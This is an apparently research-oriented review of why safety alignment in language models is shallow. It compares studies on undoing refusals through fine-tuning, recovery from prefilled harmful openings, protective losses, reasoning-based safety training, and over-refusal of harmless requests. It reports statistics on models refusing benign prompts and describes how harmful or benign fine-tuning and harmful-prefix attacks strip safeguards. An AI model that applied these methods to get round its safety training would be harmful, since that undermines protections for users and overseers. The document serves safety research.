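The table shows the forces at S = 0.9, when unsafe answers have four equally common openings and the training data match the model's own answers of each kind.

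| | One refusal opening | Four refusal openings |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound force | −0.875 | −0.20 |
| Driving force from unsafe data | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total with unsafe data | −1.125 | −0.45 |
| Driving force from safe data | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Total with safe data | +0.125 | +0.05 |

With a single opening, unsafe data undo the alignment 2.5 times as fast, and safe data strengthen it faster by the same factor.

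The rebound force works against whichever behavior is strongly dominant, whether that behavior came from pretraining or fine-tuning. Despite its name, it has no connection to the base model. At S = 0.1 with one refusal opening, for example, the rebound force is +0.125, which favors alignment. If the training data match the model's current distribution, the driving force cancels the rebound force exactly and nothing changes.

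For longer answers, the formula adds up these effects over token positions and replaces the identity kernel with the model's real one, whose relative structure Huang and colleagues assume stays stable. They suggest that the formula also fits shallow alignment, because each term is multiplied by the probability of the text so far, which is higher for short openings. The probability of any single opening does fall as it gets longer, but the probabilities of all possible openings of a given length sum to one, so this factor favors no position overall. S(1 − S), however, can shrink later in an answer, once the opening has determined the outcome, much as in Young's account.

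### Diverse refusals last longer

Huang and colleagues can't calculate these forces in a full-sized model, so they tested whether its behavior follows the predicted pattern. They trained base models first on ordinary instructions, then on safe answers, then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. Models that had learned broadly bad behavior from harmful advice also lost it after a few steps of training on good advice, so fast reversal is not specific to safety.

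They also varied the refusals while keeping the HEx-PHI requests the same. One dataset used a single fixed sentence, the second used ten stock sentences, the third used answers written by another model, and the fourth used those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on more varied refusals became safer, and they lost safety more slowly than other models starting from the same level.

This supports repetitive data as an explanation, but the theory accounts for only part of it. In the identity-kernel case, narrow data should make safety training faster, yet the narrow datasets led to lower final safety. The varied answers also contained more content than a stock refusal, so diversity wasn't the only difference.

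The pattern held when the later training used ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which Huang and colleagues chose because they expected it to push the models only weakly. However, the models had already trained on Alpaca before their safety training. The researchers themselves say that a model adapts faster to data it has seen before, so Alpaca was not a neutral choice.

### What remains after a reversal

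Huang and colleagues found that models that had lost their safety training relearned it faster if they had received more of it in the first stage. They tested this by adding a third stage that repeated the safety training, starting from checkpoints whose safety rate was within half a percentage point of the level before any safety training. These checkpoints all behaved about equally unsafely, so the difference in relearning speed suggests that later training had not completely removed the effects of the first stage.

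In Gemma-2-2B, the reversed models still gave the original safe answers a higher probability than the base model did. The average difference in log-probability was 0.23 per token after 128 steps of safety training and 0.34 after 1,024, which makes a typical token 26% and 40% more likely. About two thirds of the difference was present after the first eighth of the training. Some of it may come from the unsafe stage, which used the same requests and which the base model skipped, so the increase with longer safety training is better evidence that safety training left a trace in the outputs.

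A trace like this may be only a preference for one wording of refusal, not a deeper safety mechanism. Suppose a base model refuses 5% of the time, using four openings equally often, one of which is "Sorry". A reversed model also refuses 5% of the time but always starts with "Sorry". The probability of "Sorry" is 0.0125 in the base model and 0.05 in the reversed model, so the reversed model starts closer to relearning that opening even though it refuses no more often.

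### What curvature adds

Even fine-tuning on benign data can weaken refusal. The usual explanation is gradient conflict, in which some updates for the new task push the model in a direction that reduces safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that updates can weaken safety even if they start in a harmless direction.

They estimate the damage from a small weight change Δθ as

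½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher matrix, measures how strongly changes in the weights affect predictions on safety data. A few directions account for most of this sensitivity. If the new task's gradient has a component along them, movement in those directions grows in proportion to time t and the damage grows as t². A first-order account predicts no damage if that component is zero.

The gradient changes as the weights move, so a safeguard that checks only the first gradient can miss later damage to safety. Take two weights, x and y, where the damage to safety is 50y² and the new task's loss is −x − 0.1xy. Starting from zero, gradient descent at first moves only x, which does not affect safety. As x grows, the loss begins to slope along y too, so y also moves, reaching about 0.05t² after training time t. The damage is then about 0.125t⁴, which is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2.

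Springer and colleagues prove a general bound with this fourth power and use it to explain sudden collapses of safety. The bound explains a delayed collapse better than an immediate one. If the loss had started with a gradient of 0.1 along y, the damage would have been roughly 0.5t², which is four times the fourth-power damage at t = 1 and equal to it at t = 2. When refusals disappear in the first few steps, direct conflict is the more natural explanation.

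The main proof assumes that the model is already optimal for the relevant safety skill. Springer and colleagues say the result also holds under weaker conditions, but the version that assumes optimality is useful here because it shows that safety could be fragile even after training had fully succeeded.

Their experiments calculated how far each finished weight update overlapped with the sensitive directions. They didn't test the role of curvature directly, because measuring it took too much computation. With full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones, but with LoRA the relationship was unclear. Fine-tuning didn't always cause damage. After LoRA training on either of two benign datasets, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.10 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before.

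*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also found that gradient conflict is sufficient but not necessary to break safety. Benign fine-tuning left the internal representation of safety in place but disrupted the late-layer processing that turns it into a refusal. This fits the earlier idea that safety training mostly connects parts that already exist, because later training could break the connection and leave the parts intact.

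### How quickly other skills disappear

A model can quickly lose a skill even after long training on it, so fast loss doesn't necessarily mean that training was unfinished. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested a skill unrelated to safety. They pretrained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then trained it for 62,500 steps to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

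Retraining on half of the old questions restored nearly perfect accuracy on the other half, so the knowledge was still there. Even at the end of the new task, retraining recovered 96%. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. After further training had reduced its safety to 0%, ten example refusals restored it to about 99%. They didn't give the same ten examples to a base model, which might also have learned quickly.

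The biography result is a good counterexample to the idea that losing a skill quickly means training stopped too soon. It is weaker evidence about how quickly the model learned the skill, because the model may have mastered the question format early in those 62,500 steps.

Even an ability from pretraining can disappear from a model's output almost immediately. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on English and French, then trained it on English alone. It largely stopped producing French well before step 100, while its internal representations of French deteriorated only later. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before that deterioration, but relearned it much more slowly if they reintroduced it afterward.

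In experiments with a simpler artificial language, using a tenth of the learning rate made the model take about 10 times as long to lose the behavior, but about 100 times as long to lose the representations. We would expect this from Adam if a consistent gradient causes the loss of behavior and accumulated random steps cause the loss of representations. Very long safety training might likewise erode a model's ability to produce harmful text, but through random drift rather than by learning a better way to refuse.

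A skill can also come back without any retraining on it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly eroded as it was trained on new ones. The new answers all came from one part of the vocabulary, so early training shifted the model's activations in a common direction and hid answers that came from the other part. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shift became a hindrance, so training reduced it. Training on compliant answers, which often start alike, might similarly hide refusals. If so, the refusal rate should partly recover as that training continues, which would be easy to check.

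*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) makes training length and repetition easier to separate. Sheikh gave copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base the same number of updates on worked mathematics solutions. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, another saw 4,480 solutions once, and a third saw the first copy's problems equally often but with a new solution each time. All three then solved about 95% of the test problems. After one pass through ordinary instruction data, the first copy's accuracy fell to 86.0%, while the others stayed at about 95%. In a harsher test, the first copy's accuracy fell to 59.3%, and five updates of reasoning training then closed 98% of the gap with the second copy.

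So a skill's fragility can depend on repeated text even when the amount of training is the same. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' results on varied refusals. But the base model could already solve 94.7% of these problems, whereas safety training usually has to raise the refusal rate a lot.

*CapTrack* (2026) measured how further training on legal text affected refusal and other abilities. After DPO, the refusal measure fell by 1.1% in Qwen models and 7.1% in Llama models, while multilingual performance fell by about 9%. Refusal was therefore not unusually fragile in this experiment, though the measures aren't strictly comparable and the abilities had received different amounts of training.

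None of these experiments compares refusal with another skill after matched training. Researchers could train one base model to refuse and another on the cooking-in-rhyme control suggested earlier, then give both the same unrelated training. The first stage would need to match the number of examples and steps, the variety of answers and the final success rate. If the rhymes disappeared as fast as the refusals, the fast loss would be evidence about fine-tuning in general. If refusals disappeared much faster, researchers would need to explain what is different about safety, and unfinished learning would be only one possible explanation.

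## What changes when the data, the objective or the timing changes

If safety training were shallow only because it stopped too soon, changing the examples or the objective shouldn't make it deeper in the same number of steps. Few published experiments test this cleanly, because most compare a model that received extra training with one that didn't.

### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues built recovery examples from 256 harmful requests. Half the time the model had to refuse at once, and otherwise it had to refuse after an opening of 1 to 100 tokens from a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples and on ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers. They gave the ordinary instructions 80% of the weight in the loss so that the model's other behavior would stay the same.

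Before this training, the model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when the answer already began with 5 harmful tokens, and 57.0% of the time when it began with 40. Afterward the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%. The model's predictions also moved further from the base model's at late positions in harmful answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But Qi and colleagues compared the model before and after extra training, so the same amount of training on plain refusals might have helped too.

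In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu and colleagues compare three ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 256 requests, each for ten epochs with the same learning rate and batch size. The first used plain refusals, and the second used refusals that follow a 50-token harmful opening. The third inserted the harmful text partway through a refusal, at whichever of 32 random positions made the model most likely to continue the harmful text. The table shows how often each model failed to return to a refusal after a harmful opening.

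| Training | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from harmful text partway through | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |

If an epoch means one pass through the 256 requests, each run made only 160 updates. As in Zhao and colleagues' ten-epoch runs, that was enough for the model to learn to recover when it trained on examples of recovery, while a model trained on plain refusals for the same number of updates still failed most of the time. This comparison is good evidence that early stopping isn't the whole explanation.

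The runs had equal length but very unequal training signals. Suppose the model already refuses 99% of plain requests and recovers from 20% of harmful openings, roughly as in the first row. The gradient on its log-odds of refusing is 1 minus that probability, which is 0.01 for a plain refusal and 0.80 for a recovery example, or 80 times as large. Explaining away may therefore still account for part of the result. A model that refuses reliably learns almost nothing from more refusals, but a hundred times as many updates might still have taught it something. The experiment shows that developers can get recovery much sooner by changing the data.

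The recovery also seems to depend on the length of the harmful openings used in training. Lyu and colleagues repeated the recovery training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with openings that were always 50 tokens long. The failure rate was 1.3% after 25 harmful tokens and 4.2% after 50, but 20.6% after 75. A model that had learned to recognize harm at any point in an answer shouldn't get so much worse past the training length. Qi and colleagues trained on openings of up to 100 tokens, but the results above stop at 40, so they don't test openings longer than those in training.

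Training a model to recover from harmful openings only partly helps it recover at other positions. When 50 tokens of harmful text appeared partway through a refusal, the model trained on harmful openings failed 22.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the model trained on such interruptions and 80.4% for the model trained on plain refusals. So each kind of training worked best on the situation it covered, as we would expect if models also learn a quick solution to the new data.

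These rates come from a crude measure that counts a failure if the next 50 tokens contain no phrase from a list of refusals. It would fail a model that changed the subject and pass one that apologized and then carried on. Lyu and colleagues also don't report how the training affected general ability.

### A penalty for failing to recover

Training on recovery examples changes the data but keeps the SFT loss. Young proposes changing the objective by adding a penalty at every position in a harmful answer. The penalty is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the next token is a recovery token, such as "Sorry" or "I". It applies even beyond the harm horizon, where the ordinary objective gives no signal.

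For those late positions, Young derives the exact optimum. The penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery:

log-odds after training = log-odds in the base model + μγ^(t−1),

where μ is the strength of the penalty, t is the position, and γ, which is at most 1, makes the penalty weaker at later positions.

Take a base model that gives recovery tokens a probability of 0.01 at some point in a harmful answer. The log-odds are ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.6. A shift of 5 raises them to 0.4, which is a probability of 0.60. The KL divergence from the base model at that position is then

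0.60 × ln(0.60/0.01) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.99) ≈ 2.1,

so recovery has a price in divergence, and the model pays it at every position the penalty covers. Young expects a trade-off with fluency and knowledge for this reason, but doesn't measure one.

The result depends a lot on how likely the base model already is to produce recovery tokens. If their probability starts at 0.0001, the same shift of 5 only raises it to about 0.015. The discount matters too. With μ = 5 and γ = 0.95, the shift at position 21 is 1.8, which raises a base probability of 0.01 to only 0.06. An objective with this discount would still produce safety that fades with position, but more slowly.

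Young's theory supports the view that the usual objective is the problem, since changing the objective changes the optimum. But we can't tell from the optimum how long training takes to reach it. At p = 0.01, a penalty with μ = 5 gives a gradient on the log-odds of recovery of 5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.05. SFT on a recovery example gives a gradient of 0.99, about 20 times as large. Training with the penalty could therefore stop long before reaching a deep optimum, even if the objective has one.

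Under this penalty, a model could also get credit for recovery by writing harmful instructions in the first person, because "I" can begin "I would start by" as well as "I can't help".

### Completing the change

Bach and colleagues believe that learning is incomplete at late positions, and they tried to finish it. Their completion loss penalizes the squared logits of the 100 tokens that the base model favors most strongly in harmful contexts. They trained on mathematics problems at the same time to preserve general ability.

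The method worked on four chat models. With a harmful opening already in place, the share of harmful answers fell as follows.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

None of the models lost more than 1.2 points on any of five general benchmarks, though these don't measure over-refusal.

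The completed models trained for 15 or 20 more epochs than the originals (the paper gives both numbers), so the comparison doesn't control for training length. On Llama 2, training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples worked almost as well, with 0.8% harmful answers, so the improvement doesn't depend on the theory of base-favored tokens.

The loss may not suppress those tokens. A squared logit is smallest at zero, so the penalty lowers a logit of 4 but raises a logit of −4. For tokens with negative logits, it does the opposite of what Bach and colleagues intended.

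A simpler experiment in the same work, which involved no training, is better evidence for unfinished learning. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote each token, Bach and colleagues compared its logits with the base model's and lowered the logit of each token the base model favored more, in proportion to the difference. This amplified the changes that safety training and the rest of post-training had already made. After four-token harmful openings, the share of harmful answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

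This is close to the earlier proposal to enlarge a fine-tuning update and see whether a deeper solution appears, but it enlarges the change in the outputs instead of the weights. If post-training had changed nothing relevant to harm after the opening, exaggerating the change shouldn't have helped. The model apparently had a tendency to recover, but ordinary training had left it too weak to matter.

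However, four tokens is a short opening, and the intervention was strong. It increased divergence from the base model more than fivefold at early positions and about twelvefold at late ones. Scores on most general benchmarks stayed within about a point, but accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic statements, fell from 53.3% to 48.6%. Without a test of over-refusal, we can't tell whether the model became better at recognizing harm or just more inclined to refuse.

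### Protecting the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction. If safety sits mostly in the first tokens, protecting those tokens during later training should preserve it. They changed the loss so that the usual gradient for each token is multiplied by

2 / (1 + r^β),

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original chat model. The multiplier starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more likely. For a token that has become ten times as likely, it is 0.02 at β = 2 and 0.89 at β = 0.1. They used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest.

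Ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the first five tokens protected, the same data raised it only to 3.2%. Protection lowered the quality score of the summaries from 51.7 to 50.1, and it lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. The benign datasets did little damage to Gemma's safety even without protection.

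The Llama result is good evidence that later training did most of its damage through the first few tokens. It doesn't show why safety was concentrated in those tokens, because every explanation of shallow alignment starts from the fact that it was.

### Reasoning about safety before answering

Training a model to write down its reasoning about a request gives it more text in which to decide whether to answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of this training in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, which compares SFT, SFT with reasoning and ORPO. The table shows the share of 420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, that each model answered harmfully, and the share of 250 harmless prompts that it refused.

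| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Refused harmless | Gemma-2-9B: harmful | Refused harmless | Qwen3-8B: harmful | Refused harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

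Ordinary SFT and SFT with reasoning used the same 20,000 prompts, and Llama and Gemma trained for three epochs, or about 470 updates, with each method. Adding reasoning to the training examples made both models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests, without more training steps. The reasoning also made each example longer, so the models saw more text per step, and it came from a stronger model, GPT-4o. The result favors the data explanation over early stopping, but it doesn't separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of richer examples.

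ORPO used fewer updates, about 260, and a different set of 11,179 prompts, each with a bad answer to train against as well as a good one. It did best on the harmful prompts. The number of updates clearly wasn't the reason, but the data, the objective or both could have been, since both had changed.

The advantage of reasoning also depended on the test. On 2,000 harmful prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak, reasoning reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers only from 47.8% to 45.3%, and Qwen's rate rose slightly, from 35.3% to 36.6%. ORPO reduced the rates to 21.8% for Llama and 18.8% for Qwen.

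SFT with reasoning and ORPO may both reduce general ability. On 200 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Gemma scored about 54% after plain SFT, 42% after SFT with reasoning and 46% after ORPO. Llama scored 35.5%, 31.5% and 28.5% respectively. With so few questions, the differences for Llama could be due to chance, but Gemma's drop with reasoning is probably real.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether any of these models recover from a harmful beginning, so greater safety here doesn't necessarily mean greater depth. *ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, does measure depth, and found the largest change near the decision that training rewarded. The objective explains this more easily than a lack of time does.

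Data can also make a shortcut stop working. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,000 requests that look harmful but aren't, in 44 categories. One language model wrote the requests and tried to make them look worse with each attempt, while another judged whether they had become unsafe. A request stayed in the collection only if at least one model from a test group refused it and a final check found it harmless. A fixed set of models refused 40% of these requests on average, compared with 12% of those in XSTest, the older test.

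Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of harmful requests and harmless ones that look just like them. A model that goes by appearances can do no better than give each request a 50% chance of refusal, so the loss on its choice stays at 0.69. A model that works out what each request is for can bring the loss close to zero. On a dataset of obvious cases, both models would have a loss near zero, so the loss would not push training from one to the other. Lookalikes therefore add loss that only the better solution can remove, which a takeover required in the toy models.

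Zhang and colleagues wrote training answers that first distinguish the safe and unsafe meanings of the request, then answer the safe one, explain the risks of the other and close with a caution. They found that SFT on this data substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without harming overall safety or general ability. But a fixed structure is easy to imitate, and a model could learn to open every answer to a sensitive request with "This could mean two things" about as quickly as it learns to open with "Sorry".

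### Adding refusal directions

Training can also aim to make refusal depend on several directions in the activations, as the staged method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* does. The ordinary objective doesn't reward this, because one direction that reliably produces a refusal already removes the loss. Success with a method designed to add directions is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training would add them if it ran longer.

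Extra directions can also make a model refuse harmless requests too often. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are −3 for a harmful request and −8 for a harmless one before safety training. A single direction adds 6 for the harmful request and 2 for the harmless one, because the harmless one looks slightly suspicious. The model then refuses the harmful request 95% of the time and the harmless one 0.2% of the time. Two more directions of the same strength would keep the refusal rate for the harmful request near 100% even if one of the three failed, but they would also raise the rate for the harmless request to 12%.

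Something similar may have happened in Gemma. Nguyen and colleagues found that after plain SFT and ORPO, the most important components each contributed a similar amount to refusal, so no single one was essential. These versions refused 36.0% and 31.6% of the harmless prompts. In the version trained with reasoning, the contributions were much less even, and it refused 0.8%. One model can't establish a rule, but spreading refusal across components evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse fewer harmless prompts.

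### Starting during pretraining

Developers can also put safety material into pretraining, for example passages that reflect on why a request is harmful. The speed hypothesis explains why this could help. In the earlier example, a direct path competed with a slower solution, a product of two weights. Both weights started at 0.01, and the product caught up near t = 5,700. If pretraining had already raised both weights to 0.1, the product would have caught up near t = 65, almost 90 times sooner, while the loss was still about 0.004.

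If placing safety data earlier in training improved results, that wouldn't prove this account, because early placement usually also means more data. For example, if safety examples made up 4% of Olmo 3's 45 billion post-training tokens, they would total 1.8 billion tokens. Devoting just 0.1% of its 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens to safety text could add 5.9 billion, more than tripling the total. Elasticity predicts that the extra data alone would make safety harder to undo.

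Early data could also give the model different features. A base model trained on many explanations of harm may represent a half-written harmful answer in a way that lets later training on plain refusals carry over to it. In kernel terms, an update on a plain refusal would then have a larger effect on the half-written answer from the start of that later training.

Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the safety text the same and changing only when the model sees it. If seeing the text early only gives a model a head start, a model that sees it late should catch up with enough further training. If the two models learn different features, the gap between them could remain however long training continues.

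In an experiment from July 2026, models with different data in the final part of pretraining looked similar after SFT but diverged under preference optimization. This suggests that differences from pretraining can be hard to see after SFT. The F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 3.3 after SFT and 16.4 under preference optimization. It should be around 1 if the groups don't differ.

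An F of 3.3 is weak evidence that the models were alike after SFT, because the usual threshold for a significant difference depends on the number of models. With three groups, the threshold is 5.1 for nine models in total but 3.0 for hundreds. The later increase in F, about fivefold, could mean that the groups moved apart, or that they stayed where they were and the variation inside each group fell to a fifth.

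If the divergence is real, a difference from pretraining survived SFT with little effect on behavior, and a new objective made it visible. Different features would explain this well, since models that behave alike can still respond differently to the same training. Preference optimization with a KL penalty also tends to preserve differences between starting models, because its optimum multiplies the starting model's probabilities. A head start for a slower solution would fit too, if the loss left after SFT was too small to make that solution grow. Continuing SFT on the same data would help test whether the new objective was necessary. If the models eventually diverged there as well, more training would be enough to reveal the difference. If they diverged only under preference optimization, the change of objective would be the better explanation.
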